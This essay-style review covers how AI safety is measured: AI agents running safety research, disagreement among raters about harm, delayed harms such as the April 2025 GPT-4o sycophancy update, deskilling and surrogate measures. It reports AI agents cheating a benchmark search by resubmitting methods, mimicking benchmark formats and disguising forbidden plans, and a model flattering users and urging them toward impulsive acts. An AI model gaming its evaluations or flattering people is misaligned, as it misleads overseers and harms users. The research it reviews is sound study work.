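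Human scientists also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI-run research. Copies of one model share the same training, so their errors are more likely to coincide. The models may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. They can produce more work than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may eventually be too hard for people to follow. These reasons are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-run and human research, and they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

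The first remedy they consider is generalisation, training agents on easier tasks and relying on transfer to the hard ones. For example, researchers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it then designs better ones. But nobody can grade the hard task, so nobody can test whether the training transferred. Researchers would instead need a theory that could predict when transfer happens.

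Some people cite models' skill at writing as evidence that training on ever more verifiable tasks will eventually produce good judgement in general. Bowkis and colleagues reply that models probably learned to write well directly from human feedback, because people can judge writing fairly well. The transfer results of Yin, Fu and colleagues fit this reply. Verifier training levelled off on conversation, and a reward model based on people's preferences did much better. On tasks that are hard to supervise, however, people's preferences would be systematically mistaken.

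The second remedy, scalable oversight, could use debate or a similar procedure to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. But some parts may remain matters of judgement, such as how far an experiment on a small model applies to a much more capable one. Someone must also combine the findings, and existing procedures have no good way to do this when the findings are uncertain and share assumptions. Splitting up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, which nobody has yet shown for this kind of research.

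### Ten faults with benchmarks

AI agents have already done well on a more measurable part of safety research. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small models. For each fault, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the team held back another benchmark for testing.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly every comparison, these methods reduced misbehaviour in Petri, an audit in which one model converses with another and tries to provoke the fault. The team had not used Petri to choose the methods, so this is good evidence that the improvements transfer from fixed tests to freer conversation. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement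 didn't generalise, so it seems important to use several different measures of each fault.

The team asked 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years of experience, for ideas on seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The result shows that agents can search quickly through possible fixes, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than experienced researchers.

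A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor was also a model.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%. This experiment is weaker evidence of transfer because the agent had optimised for the same audit.

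The team did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. It also warns that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. There is therefore little direct conflict with Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about who decides whether a model's scores show that it is safe. In this study, people had already decided which ten faults mattered and how to measure them, and the agents searched for ways to improve the scores.

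They suggest testing agents on that kind of judgement by giving an agent the notes and code from a finished project whose results appeared after the agent's training data ended, and asking it to continue the work. The agent would face the same uncertainties as the original team, but researchers would already know how the project turned out.

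## How is safety measured when people disagree about harm?

Developers usually settle disagreements about harm by majority vote. Three to five people rate each chatbot reply, and the most common answer becomes the label that a classifier learns from or a benchmark uses for scoring. This works well when raters disagree because some made mistakes, but badly when they pictured different users or hold different values. The label doesn't record why they disagreed.

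### Why raters disagree

Raters sometimes make careless mistakes, such as clicking "safe" by accident when tired, but these mistakes go in both directions and tend to cancel out as more people rate the same reply. They can be common. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers set aside 19 of those raters (15%) as unreliable.

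Raters may also lack context. Suppose someone wants to lose weight and a chatbot advises them to skip breakfast. A rater who pictures a healthy adult may call this safe, while one who pictures a teenager with an eating disorder may call it dangerous. Both could be right about the person they have in mind, so averaging their answers doesn't correct an error.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested how much safety scores for health and financial advice from three leading models depend on what the judge knows about the user. A model judge scored each reply from 1 to 7, first with no information about the user and then with a profile written by a health or finance professional. Replies that scored about 5 without a profile scored about 3 for highly vulnerable users. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap. The researchers didn't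 check the judge's scores against human ratings, and the judge may have given lower scores simply because a profile mentioned hardship, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Raters with the same information may want different things from a chatbot. When a user insists that the Earth is flat, some people think the chatbot should correct the user, and others are content if it politely changes the subject. Asking more people measures this split more precisely but doesn't remove it.

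Researchers can distinguish some of these causes after the labels are collected. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a short set of rules to each DICES rater's labels and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had called a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not cover such replies, so its writers would have to decide whether they were acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing between people's values.

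### A majority of three

Suppose 60% of a population would call a certain reply harmful. If three people drawn at random rate it, and *p* is the share of the population that would call it harmful, the chance that most of them call it harmful is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

So the recorded label is "harmless" about 35% of the time, even if every rater is careful. If a second team drew three new raters, its label would differ from the first team's 46% of the time. All three raters would agree in 28% of draws, making the reply look uncontested.

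| Share of the population that says "harmful" | Majority of 3 says "harmful" | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |

Three raters are enough for harms that nearly everyone recognises. When people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, a larger panel makes it more likely that a second panel would choose the same label. But if 40% of the raters disagree with that label, it still leaves out their view.

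The number of raters a study needs depends on what it compares. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate a comparison between two models, one with 30% of its answers altered at random. When they compared majority labels on the DICES conversations, they needed 5,000 ratings to detect the difference between the models, and the result was clearest with about 40 raters per conversation. When they compared the full spread of ratings, 1,000 were enough, with about 100 raters for each of ten conversations. But on a large set of social media comments, majority labels worked best with one rater per comment and as many comments as possible. The usual three to five raters per item may therefore be too few or more than necessary.

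### Datasets that keep the disagreement

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They deliberately chose many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm. Ratings varied most for requests in the middle-to-high range of harm.

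Group differences were real but small. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Together, the measured traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the request, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27%. Balancing a panel by age, sex and politics may make it fairer, but these traits poorly predict how any one person will rate a request.

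A person's earlier ratings are a better guide to their new ones than the group's average ratings. Given someone's ratings of other requests, GPT-4.1 predicted their new ratings with an average error of about 20 points. When it was given the group's average ratings instead, the error was 25 points. The yes-or-no verdicts of WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe requests, were off by 40 points, slightly worse than random guessing. This comparison puts WildGuard at a disadvantage because the team had picked borderline requests, and a yes-or-no verdict is bound to be far from a rating of 50.

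Oesterling and colleagues looked for group differences in the DICES ratings by fitting rules to each group's majority label. Millennials, unlike older raters, tended to object when the chatbot responded warmly to a false claim and then changed the subject. College graduates objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could be taken as medical advice, while people with no more than a high school education considered it safe. Most groups rated as unsafe some conversations that the overall majority rated safe. Such rules may rest on only a few of the 350 conversations, and the analysis appears to include the 19 unreliable raters. These examples are therefore better treated as illustrations than as estimates.

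A dataset can also miss disagreement when the replies people rate are all alike. A grieving person may want a chatbot to affirm their faith, but they can't express that preference if every reply is secular. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between replies to everyday requests, and some of the replies were written to express opposing values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 leading models gave much more uniform replies. In English, those replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

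When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four replies that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries. Most of these comparisons concern what people like rather than what they consider harmful, but a safety dataset could also lack replies that express some people's values.

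Such surveys are expensive, so one alternative is to generate the comparisons. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from an existing survey of values into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons representing 20 countries. Training on them brought models up to 27.7% closer to the countries' survey profiles than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting replies more representative of their national values. But a model that matches a national profile may still serve dissenters in that country badly.

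### Disagreement inside an answer key

An automatic score can completely hide disagreement about harm. In CRMArenaPro, a customer-records benchmark, the correct response to two nearly identical requests is to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other. An agent that treats them alike scores 50%, whether it refuses both or answers both. Only an agent that distinguishes between them for no apparent reason can score 100%. The score looks reliable because it is perfectly repeatable.

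Hong and colleagues found this pair when they tried to write explicit rules for 20 benchmarks that lacked them. They gave up because tasks often conflicted. Benchmarks also conflict with one another. MobileSafetyBench requires an agent always to ask permission before sharing private information, while MPCI requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate. Improving an agent's score on one may lower its score on the other.

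The CRMArenaPro labels don't show whether someone made a mistake or two people had different ideas of privacy. Having 20 people rate each request would probably have settled this. If one label was a mistake, a large majority would have disagreed with it, whereas in a real dispute the raters would have split similarly on both requests.

Model judges can also hide disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons, and any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the replies. A benchmark that used only one of these models would report a single score without showing that a different judge would have changed it.

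### Ways to set a standard

Developers have four main alternatives to an unexplained majority label. Each makes something checkable, but none removes the need to choose between values.

| Approach | What people can check | What remains a choice of values |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Whether a reply follows the text | What the text allows, and who can change it |
| Expert rubric | Whether a reply has each listed feature | Which features matter, and how much |
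| Distribution of ratings | How many people in a given population object | Whose ratings count, and how many objections are enough to block a reply |
| Deliberation by citizens | What people recommend after hearing the arguments | Who frames the questions, and what to do if people still disagree |

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public policy on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested and rejected or postponed others.

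The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the policy, because the ranking model had already learned from human preferences and may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the text. OpenAI also kept the final decision, and says that public input is less likely to change its highest-level rules. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that letting its models act on the company's view of the social good would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore wants them to follow instructions within a published hierarchy, though writing that hierarchy also involves moral choices.

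Trained experts can disagree about harm even when they use a detailed rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, using such a rubric after a 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. By a common standard, anything below 40% is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On a five-point scale, ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the mean for suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, a modest difference.

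The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. When scoring whether replies set proper boundaries, one gave 92% of them a 2 because they didn't remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that the second gave a 4, and the average of 3 represents neither view. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each view is among psychiatrists. This measure of agreement also comes out low if most replies are of similar quality.

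A more specific rubric could fix part of this problem. If "sets proper boundaries" became "says that it is an AI" and "suggests professional help", the psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a reply did each, and a model judge could easily check both. They would still disagree about whether a reply is acceptable if the model doesn't say that it is an AI.

Members of the public can write rubrics too. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 criteria for 986 contested requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, people approved of a criterion that the reply should state a clear moral objection and another that it should keep a neutral tone without scolding, although the two are in tension. The full dataset includes both criteria, but a shorter version that keeps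 up to four popular and compatible criteria per request leaves them out.

Scores based on these rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75% of comparisons between replies, but predicted an individual's choice only a little over 60% of the time. A rubric can therefore represent a group fairly well but be much less accurate about what any one member wants. This matters more when developers use rubrics as training rewards, because the model then learns the group's compromise.

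Publishing the distribution of ratings avoids forcing a compromise. A developer could report that 60% of raters consider a reply harmful, and test whether a model predicts that figure. But a guardrail still has to allow or block the reply, and the outcome depends on whether the threshold for blocking is half of raters or two-thirds. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. Their method only adds reasons to call something unsafe, so it protects people who want more caution but not those who consider refusals harmful.

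Surveys of this kind also collect quick, separate judgements. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants did not weigh one principle against another or consider effects on society, such as large-scale political persuasion. Deliberation is meant to address this by giving people information and time to discuss a question before they answer. In November 2025, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a project with Stanford University and five other companies, brought together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss how people should use AI agents. About 1,000 people had earlier helped Anthropic draft a set of principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press.

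Researchers can test whether deliberation changes people's views by comparing participants with a control group. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one such exercise from October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions. This comparison can show the effect of taking part, but not whether the organisers asked the right questions. Broad recommendations about agents or laws are also too general to settle which individual replies are harmful, so someone has to turn them into a policy or rubric and make many smaller choices that the participants never discussed.

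### Which harms should come first?

Some researchers argue that safety work can't leave contested harms for later, and that measuring them requires involving the people affected. Silva and Oduro report that only 11% of safety papers mention direct harm to society, and that 8 of 2,182 mention race. They note that most leading companies' safety frameworks, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. They argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who decides, and that a field that rarely studies people will keep missing harms that can't be found by testing the model alone.

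Disagreement doesn't fully explain these omissions. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Most people would presumably call that harmful once they knew about it, but researchers needed evidence from the system in use to discover it. One reason to study affected people is therefore to find harms, even when people share the same values.

The opposing view is that safety research is right to start with harms that nearly everyone recognises, because labels for them are cheap and stable, and a failed safety method can't be excused as a difference of opinion. The ratings collected by Li, Mire and colleagues offer some support for this. People gave the highest ratings to requests involving immediate, tangible dangers such as crime and harm to children. Kempermann and colleagues, who want much more attention to individual users, also call tests for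 universal risks an essential foundation.

Even when people agree that something is harmful, they may disagree about how to prevent it. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to avoid encouraging suicide, yet replies about suicide were among those that most divided the psychiatrists. One put avoiding direct harm first, while another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. They may have wanted the same outcome and disagreed about which reply would achieve it, and evidence could help answer that question. Li, Mire and colleagues also warn that datasets full of clear-cut cases leave out the ambiguous requests on which safety systems are most likely to fail.

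A team that wants to start with agreed harms also has to find out which harms people agree about, and three matching ratings are not enough to show this. If people split 60 to 40 on whether a reply is harmful, three randomly chosen raters will still all agree 28% of the time. Ten raters would all agree only about 0.6% of the time.

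## How is safety measured when harm appears months later?

Developers mostly score single replies or ask users which model they prefer, and hope that good early results lead to good later ones. A few research teams have followed chatbot users for between five days and a year. The average effects they found were mostly small, and none of their studies was large enough to detect a rare, severe harm.

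### What delay does to a study

If a team studies whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier over a year, the chatbot will have changed by the time the results are in. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. Anyone who used GPT-4o throughout that year used several versions, so a study of those users would measure the versions' combined effect, after most of them had been withdrawn.

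Long-term studies also lose participants. In *Living with AI Companions*, the year-long survey of Character.AI users, about 60% of the 1,182 participants had left the recruitment platform before the follow-up, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Of the roughly 480 people they could still reach, 439 replied. Most of the loss therefore came from how the team recruited people, and a company that can contact its own users could presumably avoid much of it. The heaviest chatbot users and the people with the highest well-being were less likely to return.

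Harm can also have other causes, because people lose jobs, fall ill and end relationships over a year. Random assignment deals with this, since such events should affect both groups about equally. But it is hard to make people use a particular chatbot, or avoid all chatbots, for a year. Monitoring the conversations can't replace random assignment, because it doesn't show what happens in the rest of a user's life.

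### How many users would a trial need?

Imagine that 1 in 1,000 users of an old model has a psychiatric emergency within six months, and that a new model doubles this to 2 in 1,000. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of users needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002, so each arm needs about 23,500 users, all followed for the full six months. The researchers would expect only about 24 emergencies in one arm and 47 in the other. If 37% of participants stayed to the end, as in the Character.AI survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 63,000 people per arm.

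A change in an average is much easier to detect than a change in the rate of emergencies. To find a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation on a loneliness questionnaire, a trial needs only about 390 people per arm. This helps explain why researchers measure average loneliness rather than emergencies.

Large companies have enough users for a trial with two arms of 23,500 people each. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and the two arms together would be about 0.01% of them. Companies also routinely run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. Observing the outcome is harder, because a company sees messages and ratings but not hospital admissions. It would have to question users months later, or get their consent to check their medical records.

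### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account of how the update had passed its checks.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

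Before the launch, the new version looked good in offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested replies about suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance.

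The only warnings came from informal tests, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before its release. Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and chose to launch it.

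The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

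OpenAI then changed its launch process. It added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and explain known limitations when it announces updates.

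This fault became visible within days, and OpenAI did not estimate how many people it harmed. The case is still relevant to delayed harm because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on users' immediate approval. The A/B test was therefore likely to miss any harm from responses that users liked at the time. The testers' doubts were better evidence here, but one case doesn't show that such doubts are reliable, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Its list of changes also doesn't include following the same users for months.

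An experiment has since reproduced the conflict between early approval and later effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people briefly try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. In a separate three-week trial, people who discussed personal problems with the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral version (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

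A company that relied on the preference test would therefore have picked the version with the worse result after three weeks. But the difference was small, and people in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others or report worse moods. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical agreement might do damage.

### Following chatbot users for weeks or months

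*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. The teams registered their research questions in advance (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025).

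The differences between the groups were small. At the same amount of daily use, people with the expressive voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. The trial is better known for finding that people who used the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent. But participants chose how long to use it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

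The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups, but the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study. The researchers excluded people who missed three consecutive days in a week, so the results may leave out anyone who stopped because the chatbot upset them. If a severe harm affected 1 in 1,000 people, a trial of this size would include about one case on average.

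*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment that did include a group without a chatbot. Its 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But with about 90 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

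Repeated use can itself change how people see a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people sought relationship advice on five consecutive days from a chatbot that either did or didn't draw on personal information. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. A developer who tracked only the personalised version could easily have attributed the change to personalisation.

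The strongest evidence on dependence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who compared warm and cold versions of a chatbot for four weeks. In that time, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. When the warm version was also used for emotional conversations, the figure was one in 11. They inferred the pattern from trends in people's ratings, so it is an early warning sign, not a diagnosis. People who used a warm version every weekday also became more interested in future AI companionship, which a one-session test would have missed because a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

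The Character.AI survey lasted much longer, but it was not an experiment. Heavier early use predicted heavier use a year later, and that later use was associated with slightly lower well-being and less time with other people. The same questionnaire measured later use, well-being and time with others, so unhappy or isolated people may have turned to chatbots more.

| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Main effect |
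|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 completed, of 2,539 | 28 days | Expressive voice or text | Dependence 0.11 points lower with the voice, on a 1–5 scale |
| *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | 21 days | AI companion or word games | No overall effect |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | Chatbot with or without personal information | Repeated use mattered more than personalisation |
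| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, of whom 89% completed | 4 weeks | Warm or cold versions | Sadness at parting 6 points higher with warm versions, on a 0–100 scale; no clear effect on emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral version | Social satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations lower |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 439, of 1,182 | About 12 months | Heavier or lighter users | Well-being 0.02–0.03 standard deviations lower, through continued use |

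These results suggest that using a chatbot for a few weeks does the average adult little measurable harm. They don't rule out serious harm to a small minority, or effects that build up over years.

### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may gradually lose the ability to work without it. This is hard to notice because their results can improve in the meantime. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), a set of randomised experiments with 1,222 people, found that AI help improved performance on arithmetic and reading tasks at first. When participants lost that help after 10–15 minutes, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

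*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, also found that people's scores while using AI overstated how well they did alone afterwards. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that short experiments, which measure a drop in performance minutes after people lose an assistant, don't establish a lasting loss of skill. A widely discussed study of colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) looked at doctors in routine practice instead. After clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted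 Verification* notes that the study only compared results before and after, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. But the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in the earlier study. Although the trial ran from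 November 2021 to June 2025, it measured growths found rather than cancers prevented.

### When can an early measure replace a late one?

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that replaces a later outcome. A surrogate can be badly misleading, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed in the late 1980s. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so many doctors expected encainide and flecainide, which suppressed those beats, to save lives. The trial took patients whose extra beats had responded to treatment and randomly assigned them to one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

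The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs could also cause fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which a count of extra beats did not capture. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter requirement in 1989. Once we know a patient's early measure, knowing which treatment they received should tell us nothing more about their later outcome:

P(late outcome | early measure, treatment) = P(late outcome | early measure)

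This condition is very demanding, and a single trial can rarely establish it. Researchers also compare many trials to see whether larger improvements in the early measure go with larger improvements in the late outcome. This evidence applies best to treatments that work in similar ways, because a new kind of treatment may have new side effects.

Users' approval of a chatbot could fail as a measure of safety for the same reason as the heartbeat count. Satisfied users may well be better off on average, but a developer can raise satisfaction through flattery, which might harm users in other ways.

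No AI safety measure appears to have passed such a test. The closest example comes from medical AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also waited to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the later result was reassuring because it was no worse with AI support. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

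To validate a sycophancy score, a company could randomly assign users to a dozen versions of a chatbot with different scores and follow them for a year. The score would be a promising surrogate if versions that scored better also left users better off. Kirk and colleagues ran a smaller, month-long study with five versions. Users' first impressions of how engaging the warm versions were did not last, but their ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. Even a stable rating may be a poor measure of well-being. A validated score could also stop predicting well-being once developers trained models to improve it, or once a new model pleased people in other ways.

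### Incident reports and lawsuits

Incidents can reveal harms that no trial was designed to find. A 2024 Florida lawsuit claimed that Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide. Such a case can expose months of conversations and internal company documents that researchers would not otherwise see. This evidence may show how a harm developed and whether the company ignored warnings. Kirk and colleagues note that lawsuits over young users' deaths have also led to changes in safeguards. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement can end the case before a court tests them.

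Lawsuits can't show how common a harm is. A family has to discover the conversations, connect them with the death and find a lawyer, so an unknown share of cases never reaches court. People whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue. Some of the deaths would have happened without the chatbot. If a service had 20 million users and 10 in every 100,000 similar people died by suicide each year, about 2,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the service had no effect. A dozen lawsuits could not show whether the service raised or lowered that number.

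Companies can publish rates because they know how many users they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 500 million weekly users, that would be 750,000 people. The estimate counts signs in conversations. It doesn't measure harm in people's lives, and it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the attachment. If OpenAI regularly published this estimate using the same method, outsiders could at least see whether the rate changed after a new model came out.

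## What evidence would show a streetlight effect?

Counting papers can show that AI safety research is concentrated in checkable domains, but not that the concentration is a bias or misleads anyone. No published study appears to have tested for either. Scientists in other fields have tested their own research for the same bias, and their debates about the results show what a convincing test requires.

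### Ignored genes

Humans have about 19,000 genes that carry instructions for making proteins, but biologists mostly study a minority of them. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues investigated why in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018). They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and the amount of its protein in cells. They then trained a statistical model on 90% of 12,948 genes and used it to predict how many papers had been published about each of the other 10%.

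The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings. Using only 15 of the features gave nearly the same accuracy (0.61), and scientists already suspected that all 15 made genes easier or harder to study with traditional methods. A similar model predicted each gene's funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a correlation of 0.70. Using only known links between genes and diseases gave a correlation of 0.43.

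To test whether the popular genes were also the important ones, Stoeger and colleagues measured importance using surveys of the whole genome, which don't depend on a gene's popularity. By these measures, the most studied genes were three to five times as likely to be important, but they received 13 times as much attention as the least studied. Biologists favour important genes, but the gap in attention is much larger than the gap in importance.

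These figures alone don't prove bias, because the best amount of research on a gene need not be proportional to its importance. Evidence that the neglected genes could have been studied is more persuasive. About 27% of the genes had never been the subject of a full publication, yet scientists already had data that could guide an experiment on 83% of those. One long-neglected gene, C1orf106, had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

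*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that large experiments often flag neglected genes, but scientists leave them out when they write up the results. Something similar could happen in AI safety if a team tested a method on both code and counselling but published only the results for code. A count of papers would then show that counselling was missing, but not whether anyone had tested the method on it.

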